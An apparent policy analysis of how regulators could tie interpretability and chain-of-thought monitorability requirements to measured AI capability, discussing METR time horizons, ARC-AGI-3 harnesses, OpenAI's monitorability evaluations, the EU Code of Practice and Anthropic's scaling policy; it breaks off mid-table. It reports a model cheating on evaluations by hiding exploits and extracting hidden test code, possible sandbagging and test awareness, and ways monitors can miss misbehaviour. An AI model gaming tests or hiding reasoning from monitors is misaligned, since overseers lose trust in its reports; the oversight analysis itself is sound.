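The research organisation Epoch AI summarises a model's general ability in a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the software engineering version of the index, Fable scores 167 and Astra 164. The regulator's choice of index would therefore determine which of these two models faced the stricter requirement.

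A high score doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

Dividing a measure of understanding by such an index, and requiring that the ratio never fall, works only if the index has a true zero, a score that means no capability at all. The Celsius scale has no true zero, which is why 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10.

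When a capability index has no true zero, whether a new model passes can depend on where the index's designers put zero. Suppose an old model scores 150 and its developer has explained 30 per cent of it. The new model scores 164, with 33 per cent explained. The ratio of percentage explained to score rises from 0.200 to 0.201, so the new model passes. If the designers had subtracted 100 from every score, the differences between models would be the same, but the ratio would fall from 0.60 to 0.52 and the new model would fail.

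A regulator can avoid this by using differences between scores. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the length of task a model completes 80 per cent of the time. If harm is proportional to that length, the allowed miss rate should halve every five points:

m = m₀ × 2^(−(C − C₀) ÷ 5)

C is the model's score, and m₀ is the miss rate allowed for a reference model that scores C₀. Moving the scale's zero point shifts C and C₀ equally, so the allowed miss rate stays the same. Astra scores four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, so under this formula its allowed miss rate would be a little over 40 per cent lower.

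Requiring a constant ratio of coverage to capability would fail even if the capability measure had a true zero. A developer that had explained 90 per cent of a model with a task length of one hour would have to explain 720 per cent of a model with a task length of eight hours. A limit on the product of miss rate and task length is at least possible to meet, because the miss rate can keep shrinking.

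#### Task length

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of task length, and it has a true zero. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. They timed the experts on a collection of mostly software and research tasks, then tested models on the same ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes.

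According to the forum post *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, METR hopes the measure can serve as an "omnibenchmark", a way to compare almost any model on almost any task by how long the task would take people. A common unit would make a threshold much easier to write, but eight hours of work on one task may be far more dangerous than eight hours on another.

Some of the measure's problems would matter more if a regulator used it to set requirements than they do when it is used to chart progress. METR fits each model's results with a two-parameter curve, whose easy and hard ends cannot be adjusted separately. METR (2026) acknowledges that, as a result, a model that gets better at the tasks it completes 20 per cent of the time can end up with a shorter 80 per cent horizon. If the regulator used the 80 per cent horizon, improving a model on its hardest tasks could make its interpretability requirement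 less strict.

A model's measured capability can also change because the test was revised. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the horizons it had calculated for earlier models changed somewhat. Such a revision could move a model near a threshold into another tier. By February, METR (2026) described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

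Measurements are also scarce. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that some models may not be measured until a while after release and that others may never be. A regulator that relied on the index before release would need someone to pay for much more testing.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the longest task a leading model can complete would now take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in METR's new collection are estimates, not measurements.

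Taken at face value, a measured capability of one 40-hour working week would mean an allowed miss rate of 0.25 per cent under the illustrative curve, which would require about 1,200 test cases. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold each year, so developers at the frontier would need about 12,000 cases a year later and 120,000 the year after that. The rule would quickly amount to a ban unless inspection improved at a similar rate.

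Models appear less capable on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations for METR, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam finds an even larger gap between benchmark estimates and real work in data from inside AI companies. He estimates that, at 80 per cent reliability, Google's models can complete real tasks of about 9 minutes and OpenAI's can complete tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times as long for Google's models and 33 times as long for OpenAI's.

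If the curve used tasks completed at 80 per cent reliability, the allowed miss rate for OpenAI's models would be about 38 per cent using Naam's figure and 1.1 per cent using the benchmark. Naam's lower capability estimate may be more realistic for everyday research, but it is less reassuring about hacking, because a model can often check for itself whether an attempt has worked, as it can on the benchmark.

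### One model with three task lengths

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good test of how a capability-indexed threshold would work in practice. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

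The model's time horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts. The last two columns apply the illustrative curve to each result:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | Allowed miss rate | Cases needed with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 0.9% | about 340 |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 0.14% | about 2,100 |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | under 0.04% | over 8,100 |

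The estimates are also statistically uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first runs from 5 to 40 hours, which corresponds to allowed miss rates of 2 to 0.25 per cent. The interval for the second runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

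METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. That makes sense for measuring whether a model can do the task honestly, but if a threshold used this method, a model that cheated more would appear less capable and face a looser requirement. Counting cheating as success isn't right either, since finding a shortcut through a week-long task doesn't show that a model can do a week's work. One solution would be to use the 11.3 hours for capability and treat the cheating as evidence that a dangerous flaw is more likely. If that evidence doubled q, for instance, the allowed miss rate would fall from 0.9 to 0.44 per cent.

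METR still judged that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It also concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement.

This is a strong argument for broad tiers. METR could tell whether the model was above or below a distant threshold without knowing its horizon to within a factor of twenty. If the tiers were narrow, each covering one doubling of task length, the range from 5 to 40 hours would span three of them, and the regulator would be drawing distinctions that the test cannot support.

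Whoever measures capability also needs to be independent, because the result determines how strict the interpretability test is. OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

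Capability scores can vary just as much without cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that models must learn to play without instructions. A program called a harness presents each game to the model, relays the model's moves to the game and controls what the model can remember.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9 per cent with the other, which preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories. Scores with the standard harness ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed.

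Suppose a regulator allows a miss rate of 10 per cent for scores below 50, 1 per cent for scores from 50 to 90, and 0.1 per cent above 90. With the same parameters, Astra would be in the lowest tier with the standard harness at medium reasoning effort (38.6 per cent), in the middle tier at maximum effort, and in the top tier with the other harness.

ARC Prize reports both results because the standard harness makes comparisons fair by testing every company's model under the same conditions, while the other result shows what a model can do with features its developer designed. A safety threshold should probably use the higher score, since customers and attackers would choose the features that work best.

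The regulator would at least have to avoid comparing scores from different harnesses. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the first score came from the special harness and the second from the standard one. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake in its own coverage. When both models use the standard harness, Astra's score is about eight times Sol's instead of thirteen.

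### When the test underestimates the model

A threshold that rises with measured capability gives developers a reason to want low scores. Getting a model's best performance, known as elicitation, takes effort, and a developer could put in less. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes would significantly raise a model's time horizon. The post is about companies that want to look good, but with so few tasks, a developer facing a threshold could also gain from one or two extra failures.

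Developers also have a commercial reason to publish high scores. OpenAI put the 99.9 per cent score in the opening paragraph of Astra's announcement, and it could hardly ask a regulator to use 62.7 per cent instead. A rule could use the highest score that a developer has published or anyone has reproduced. This wouldn't help with models that a company uses only internally, or with dangerous skills that it doesn't want to advertise. For those, outside testers would need permission to fine-tune the model and enough time to try different harnesses.

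The model itself might sandbag, or underperform on purpose. Hubinger's reply is to fine-tune the model on the skill being tested. In a sandbagging trial at the UK AI Security Institute, inspectors did badly even with fine-tuning, but they had to say which models were hiding something. That doesn't refute Hubinger, because a threshold needs only an estimate of what each model can do. Still, testers can fine-tune only for skills they already suspect. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested. Its scores on one group of biology tests fell slightly, and Zvi worries that this could be sandbagging, though he says he is more concerned about sandbagging in general than about these scores.

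Training compute is a useful check here because a model's behavior cannot disguise it. The regulator could predict a score from the model's compute and the results of similar models. If the measured score was far below the prediction, the regulator would use the predicted score to set the threshold until the developer explained the difference. Some honest developers whose training had gone badly would face too strict a requirement, but this seems tolerable if they can appeal.

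A correct measurement can also become out of date, because people keep improving the harness and tools after a model has passed its review. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports, for example, that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages when the history became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent without any further training.

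A safety margin would cover some of these later gains. If the regulator expects a model's task length to grow up to threefold before the next review, it can set the threshold for three times the measured length. At 11.3 hours, this would reduce the allowed miss rate from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent and raise the number of test cases from about 340 to just over 1,000. A larger gain would require a new review, but someone would first have to detect the gain. Developers change their software constantly, and if they have released the model's parameters publicly, the improvement may come from someone unknown to the regulator.

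## Comparison with the previous model

A regulator who cannot say how well developers should understand a model could instead require them to understand each new model at least as well as the previous one. The previous model's result on a test of understanding would set the minimum for the new model on the same test, so nobody would have to decide how much understanding is enough.

This rule, the predecessor comparison, has at least three versions. With U for measured understanding and C for measured capability, they are:

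- No decline: U(new) ≥ U(old).
- Minimum ratio: U(new) ≥ k × U(old). If k is 0.97, the new model may score up to 3 per cent lower than the old one.
- Proportional gain: U(new) ÷ U(old) ≥ C(new) ÷ C(old). If capability doubles, understanding must at least double.

Like any fixed ratio of understanding to capability, the proportional version needs a capability index with a true zero and can demand a score above the maximum. A workable version applies to the shortfall, 1 − U:

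1 − U(new) ≤ (1 − U(old)) × C(old) ÷ C(new)

If the old model scores 0.6 out of 1 and the new one completes tasks twice as long, the shortfall from a perfect score must halve from 0.4 to 0.2, so the new model needs 0.8. This is a capability-indexed threshold, except that its starting level comes from the old model's score instead of a calculation of tolerable harm.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is attractive mainly because nobody has to defend a number such as 90 per cent. People have usually been using the old model for months, so they have some idea of how much harm it does. Some errors in the test also cancel out. If inspectors find real flaws half as often as planted ones in both models, the ratio between the two scores is still correct.

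### Written reasoning as a test case

OpenAI already publishes a score for chain-of-thought monitorability that a regulator could compare from one release to the next. Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's written reasoning can predict properties of its behaviour. Many recent models write out this reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model, the monitor, reads it for signs of cheating or other misbehaviour.

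A model's written reasoning is an output of its internal computation, which remains as opaque as before. A developer could therefore get a high score without being able to explain a single feature or circuit.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning can still be informative. On hard tasks, the model may need to write its reasoning down. Information in an ordinary transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a long series of steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. On easier tasks, the model may write its reasoning down out of habit, without needing to. Harmless-looking reasoning is therefore weak evidence of safety when the model could have done the harmful reasoning without writing it down.

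OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of its paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes chain-of-thought monitoring as a complement to interpretability. OpenAI also suggests using the same tests to compare monitors that read a model's internal activity. If developers did this, the score would measure interpretability in the proper sense, and a regulator could compare it across models in the same way.

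### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's 13 evaluations are of three types:

- In an intervention test, researchers change the problem, for example by adding a hint, and see whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- In a process test, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, researchers can check something about the result, such as whether a program cheats, and the monitor has to predict it.

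Intervention tests are the hardest to score. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) counts an outcome as caused by the intervention if it occurs with the intervention but would not have occurred without it. Nobody can observe a single response both with and without the intervention, so researchers collect many responses under each condition and compare how often the outcome occurs.

The score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the basic formula:

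g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor detects, or one minus the miss rate. Specificity is the share of the other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. (For intervention tests, the specificity is itself an average of two terms.)

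Because the score is the product of sensitivity and specificity, a rise in specificity can hide a fall in sensitivity. Suppose the monitor detects 90 per cent of misbehaviour in the old model and 75 per cent in the new one, but its specificity rises from 80 to 96 per cent. The score is 0.72 both times, so the new model passes a rule that the score must not fall, although the miss rate has risen from 10 to 25 per cent. A regulator who cares mainly about missed misbehaviour should compare the monitor's sensitivity on the two models at the same false-alarm rate.

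#### Longer reasoning and larger models

OpenAI tested its own reasoning models, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking, and three from other companies: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. It found most frontier models fairly monitorable. Monitoring their reasoning worked much better than monitoring only their actions and answers, but scores were very low on one test of whether flattery shows up in the reasoning.

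Models that reasoned for longer generally scored higher. Asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, and reading its reasoning about them raised scores further. OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs, which reward a model for successful answers, and found that it rose early and then changed little.

To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by up to about a hundredfold, then trained them all on the same reinforcement learning tasks in maths, science and coding. A larger model does more computation for each piece of text it writes, so it has more opportunity to reason without writing the reasoning down. A smaller model may also be worse at using written reasoning. OpenAI therefore varied how long each model reasoned and compared models at equal capability.

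OpenAI found that a developer planning to run a large model with little reasoning could often use a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor, but would need more computing power to answer. OpenAI calls this extra computing power, together with any slight loss of capability, a monitorability tax. The evidence is fairly thin, because the researchers trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. They also measured capability only on subjects similar to those in the training tasks.

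A rule is harder to write because scores vary with reasoning length. Suppose the old model scores 0.70 at its usual setting, and the new one scores 0.60 at its lowest reasoning setting and 0.80 at its highest. Whether the new model passes depends on the setting the regulator chooses. Comparing the models at equal length shows whether a page of reasoning has become less informative, but in practice a monitor reads however much the model writes. A regulator should probably test the settings that customers use, and let developers remove short settings at which their models score low.

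### From scores to release decisions

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Hubinger, recommend that developers publish monitorability scores in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. They also want developers to consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. They give three examples:

- A developer might decide whether to go ahead with a new architecture whose reasoning people cannot monitor, and explain the decision in the system card if it releases the model.
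- If monitorability falls during training, the developer might go back to an earlier saved copy.
- If supervising the model's reasoning made it dramatically better aligned at the cost of a small fall in monitorability, the developer might accept the fall.

The third example conflicts with a strict no-decline rule. Korbak and colleagues warn that a firm commitment to preserve written reasoning in its current form could stop developers from adopting a better safety method. They prefer an overall judgement of risk that also considers how well the monitoring system performs and how likely the model is to misbehave. They also say that nobody knows what level of monitorability is sufficient in a given domain. Comparing a model with its predecessor is meant for this situation, but it cannot show that the predecessor's level was sufficient.

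In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) promise that OpenAI will report monitorability results in the system cards of its future frontier reasoning models. They also added results to the existing cards for o3, GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking, and released most of the datasets so that other developers could report comparable scores.

The promise doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular response if a score falls. It also applies only while monitoring written reasoning remains an important layer of the company's safety strategy. If OpenAI stopped relying on that monitoring because scores had fallen, the reports could end when outsiders most needed them.

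### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and gave it three different views of each model's work. The last two columns show what two versions of the predecessor comparison would have decided:

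| What the monitor reads | Astra's score compared with Sol's | No decline | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Lower at most reasoning lengths, with a narrower gap at long ones | Fail | Fail |
| Reasoning and actions | Lower at most output lengths | Fail | Fail |
| Actions only | Higher | Pass | Depends on the size of the rise |

A no-decline rule based on either of the views that include reasoning would therefore have blocked Astra. The combined view is the most relevant, because OpenAI's monitoring system for released models uses it. OpenAI calls the fall "substantial" but doesn't give a number. A minimum ratio of 97 per cent would probably have blocked Astra too, but a lower one might have let it through.

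The reasoning score fell mostly because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing. When the researchers compared reasoning of similar length, the gap largely closed on several tests, although Astra still did worse on one about destructive actions and one about whether a patient's stated opinion had influenced a medical answer. Removing the short reasoning settings might therefore have restored the reasoning score, but it would have been less likely to restore the combined score, which was lower even at the longest output lengths.

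Astra can also do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may be about ten times as long as before. If a model no longer needs to write down its reasoning for a task, a monitor has less to read, even if the model is honest.

Astra's higher score for actions is partly misleading. On some medical questions, its answers more often mentioned the information that had influenced them. But on a set of impossible programming tasks, its higher score came mainly from the monitor wrongly flagging GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator would have to read examples, as OpenAI did, to tell whether a higher score reflects a more transparent model or errors by the monitor.

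#### Was it reasonable to release Astra?

OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its alignment tests suggested that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to follow security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, for example, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

This is decent evidence, but it comes from a monitor, and monitors have become less reliable for Astra. Assuming all the flags were correct, the monitor would have to be less than half as good at detecting Astra's misbehaviour (34 ÷ 73 is 47 per cent) for the two models to have misbehaved equally often. Such a large drop seems unlikely, but a smaller one would still make Astra look better than it is. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. The test's errors may therefore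 differ between the two models, which would make the comparison less reliable.

OpenAI's decision resembles the third example from Korbak and colleagues, in which better alignment justifies a loss of monitorability, but their example concerns a small loss. OpenAI adds that it will not accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It doesn't say what the limit is, so outsiders cannot tell whether a future model has crossed it.

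A no-decline rule would have given OpenAI a strong reason to train Astra's written reasoning to look more informative. That could raise the score while making the reasoning a worse guide to how the model reaches its answers. Guan and colleagues say OpenAI tries not to put strong pressure directly on the reasoning. A regulator could help by keeping some tests secret and requiring developers to disclose any training that rewards particular kinds of reasoning.

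### An unsafe starting point

A predecessor comparison assumes that the old model was acceptable. If it wasn't, every later model can pass without becoming acceptable.

Suppose the monitor misses 40 per cent of dangerous behaviour in the first model and in each of its successors. The successors all pass because understanding never declines. If the harm from undetected behaviour rises tenfold with each model, so does the expected harm. The proportional version would prevent this if the capability index tracked harm, since the miss rate would have to fall to 4 per cent and then 0.4 per cent. But if the first model was too risky, its successors could be just as risky and still pass.

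The obvious remedy is to set a minimum score for the first model. This brings back the absolute standard that the comparison was meant to avoid, but only once. After that, a regulator could raise the minimum whenever an incident showed that it was too low.

A good average starting score can hide a weak spot, as with the flattery test. An average also lets a gain on a harmless task offset a loss on a dangerous one. The regulator could instead require no decline on each test separately, but with 24 independent tests and a 5 per cent chance of a false decline on each, an equally monitorable model would fail at least one of them 71 per cent of the time. Requiring stronger evidence of decline on each test would solve this but make real declines harder to detect. A better compromise might be to choose a few dangerous behaviours in advance and compare those separately.

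### Small losses that add up

A minimum ratio of 97 per cent can still allow a large loss over many releases, because each model is compared only with the one before it. If each model loses the permitted 3 per cent, the score after n releases is 0.97ⁿ times the original. That is 74 per cent after ten releases and about half after 23.

These losses could accumulate quickly. OpenAI's releases between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-6 Astra include GPT-5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 Sol. Losing 3 per cent at each of these five steps would leave GPT-6 Astra with 86 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's score. A developer could also split an update that would fail the comparison into a series of smaller ones.

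A strict no-decline rule has a milder form of the same problem, because tests cannot detect very small declines. If the score were a simple detection rate of 80 per cent, for instance, it would take about 2,100 test cases per model to show that a drop of 2.4 percentage points was not due to chance. With fewer cases, small losses would be mistaken for measurement error and could accumulate.

One remedy is to compare each new model with the best earlier score instead of the latest, but the highest of several measurements usually overstates the true score. Suppose ten equally monitorable models have a true score of 0.80, and the typical measurement error is 0.02. The highest of their ten measured scores will be about 0.83 on average. If a new model must reach 97 per cent of the best score, the threshold will be about 0.806, and an equally monitorable eleventh model would fail more often than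 not.

It would be better for the regulator to choose one reference model, measure it very thoroughly, and compare every later model with it. The total permitted loss would then be 3 per cent, however many releases there were. After a few years, the reference model might be so weak that the regulator would learn little about new models from the comparison and would have to choose another. Each replacement would allow some further loss, but replacements would be far less frequent than releases.

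### Measuring the old model again

A better monitor raises the score of any model. Suppose a monitor gives an old model a score of 0.60. A year later, a better monitor gives its successor 0.66, and the developer reports an improvement. But if the better monitor gives the old model 0.75, the successor is harder to monitor.

The remedy is to test both models with the same monitor, test version and settings. The developer therefore has to keep the old model in working order and pay to test it again. This is practical, since OpenAI compared Astra and Sol this way.

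A developer might object that oversight has improved, because people can detect more misbehaviour in the new model (0.66) than they ever could in the old one (0.60). That is a fair point if the only question is the risk at release. But the monitor would also have made the old model safer, and the developer has lost part of that benefit by building a less transparent model. I think a regulator should publish both comparisons and base a no-decline rule on the one that uses the same monitor for both models.

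Retesting is also necessary when researchers correct a scoring mistake. In a test of sandbagging, monitorability appeared to fall late in a large training run under the original method. Guan and colleagues later found that the fall was noise.

For each problem, the researchers collected 30 responses with an instruction or hint meant to change the model's behaviour, and 30 without it. They kept every problem on which the behaviour was more common with the instruction or hint. Even if the instruction or hint had no effect, roughly half the problems would be kept by chance. As real sandbagging became rarer, these chance cases made up more of the data, and the monitor lost points for failing to explain behaviour that the instruction or hint had not caused.

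The new method uses 60 per cent of the responses to decide whether the effect is large enough to count and the rest to calculate the score, so a lucky result in the first group doesn't inflate the score. Under this method, fewer than 10 per cent of the problems remained valid from about step 600 of training, so Guan and colleagues no longer report a score for that period. A no-decline rule based on the old method could have rejected a model because of a statistical error.

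When the correction removes a model's score, a rule has to cover what happens next. A model could even lose its score for a good reason, because it has stopped misbehaving in the test. OpenAI expects missing scores to become more common as alignment improves. Letting every model without a score pass would reward one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. A regulator could instead ask for a harder test, or use tests of ordinary reasoning that don't depend on misbehaviour, though it is unclear how well those predict real failures.

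### Models without a predecessor

A new developer has no earlier model of its own, so the easiest solution is to compare with another developer's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, compares the monitorability of its model with that of GLM-5.3-Flash. GLM is a strong model of similar size whose parameters anyone can download. It also shows its full reasoning and has several settings for how much it reasons, so researchers can make a fair comparison.

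The regulator should choose the comparison model, because a developer would have a reason to choose one that is easy to beat. The regulator also needs a policy for developers with several models on the market. Otherwise, a company could present its least monitorable small model as the predecessor of its new flagship.

Comparison is harder when the new model has a different architecture. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares DiffusionGemma, which refines many words at once instead of writing them one after another, with an ordinary Gemma model. The two models had similar monitorability, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter reasoning, which would normally lower its score. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the only outcome-property dataset in the comparison, so researchers had no score for that type of test.

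This comparison was possible because both models write reasoning that people can read. Some experimental models instead pass lists of numbers from one reasoning step to the next and may not need to put any of their thoughts into words. Such a model would get a very low score on the old test, or none at all. Under a no-decline rule, its developer would have to show that people can monitor it at least as well by another method, such as reading its internal activity, which seems reasonable.

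The concern already applies to commercial models. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before each word. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, urged the company to lead efforts towards an industry-wide monitorability standard. A shared reference model would be a sensible part of such a standard, because judging companies only against their own earlier models gives the least transparent company the easiest target.

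### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter already compares a model with its predecessor, but on risk and capability rather than on how well the model is understood.

Under the Code, a developer may compare a new model with a "safe reference model", separately for each large-scale risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

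- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer has enough information about how it works and behaves.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise, knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk, and finds no other reasonable grounds to expect an increase. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must also be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible errors and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.

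The developer of a model with this status does not have to arrange outside evaluations of that risk or give independent evaluators free access to the model to study it. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer may not have to publish summaries of its safety documents. The developer must still justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

A model that doesn't qualify can still go on the market after the full assessment. The provision therefore determines how much checking a model needs, whereas a no-decline rule would determine whether it can be released. Frontier models will rarely qualify, because they usually score higher than their predecessors. For example, GPT-6 Astra could hardly qualify for cyber risk by comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI describes Astra as a significant step up in that area.

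A fall in understanding could matter indirectly, because the Code lists a lack of explainability or transparency among the possible sources of large-scale risk. A known fall in monitorability might therefore be a reasonable ground to deny the exemption. It is less clear whether a new architecture matters in itself, because two published English texts of the chapter differ. The PDF copy includes architecture among the differences developers should consider, but the same passage on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page mentions only capabilities, behavioural tendencies and safety measures.

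The Code addresses several weaknesses of comparing a model with its predecessor. If the reference model loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another or complete all the checks it skipped. This protects against an unsafe starting point, though harm could occur before the deadline. The Code also appears to prevent small losses from adding up across successive models. A newer model must complete the full assessment before it can become a reference, so one that skipped parts probably cannot serve as the reference for the next. Developers must also allow a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

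The rules for older models are weaker. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can be a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as the developer has enough information about it and no reason to think it unsafe. The rules are harder for new developers to meet. They can use another company's model if they know enough about it, which is presumed if they have everything needed to assess it fully, including its parameters. A competitor will rarely share that much, and even a downloadable model may come without details of its training.

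The EU could turn this provision into a test of understanding by adding a condition that people can explain or monitor the new model at least as well as the reference model, using the same tools for both. Developers who met the condition would still get only a lighter review, and those who failed it could still release their models after a full review.

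## What developers' policies and laws require now

None of the policies or laws described below makes a model's training or release depend on a measured level of interpretability. Several do call for stronger security, monitoring or written arguments as models become more capable.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers policies published by twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The companies describe how they will evaluate models for severe risks and how they will reduce those risks through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability. Anthropic's policy is worth examining in detail because interpretability appears in both its first and latest versions.

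### Anthropic's safety levels

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens (Anthropic, 2023). Each level paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the precautions that models with those capabilities would need. Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its models' capabilities called for precautions it did not yet have in place.

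The first policy was quite precise about capability. One of the triggers for the third level, ASL-3, was a set of tasks such as writing a simple program that spreads from computer to computer. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

Anthropic was much vaguer about interpretability. In a tentative sketch of ASL-4, it guessed that it would need "sufficient progress" in interpretability, alignment training and model evaluations to make an affirmative case that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. It also said that ASL-4 might require using interpretability to show mechanistically that a model was unlikely to do certain catastrophic things, and called this an unsolved research problem. Had Anthropic adopted this, it would have been an interpretability requirement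 tied to a model's capability, but without a numerical threshold.

By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) firmly required an affirmative case, but described the evidence more broadly than before. The company had to write one for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The case had to explain how the company had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels, using "evidence on AI alignment" among other things. Interpretability could supply some of that evidence, as could behavioural tests.

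In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. To avoid relying on those judgements alone, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

### Version 3 and the industry as a whole

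Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic makes this distinction because it believes that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy also no longer defines safety levels for future models, because Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid. Instead, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make at each capability threshold.

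The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and has four thresholds:

| What models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommended to all frontier developers | Interpretability named? |
|---|---|---|---|
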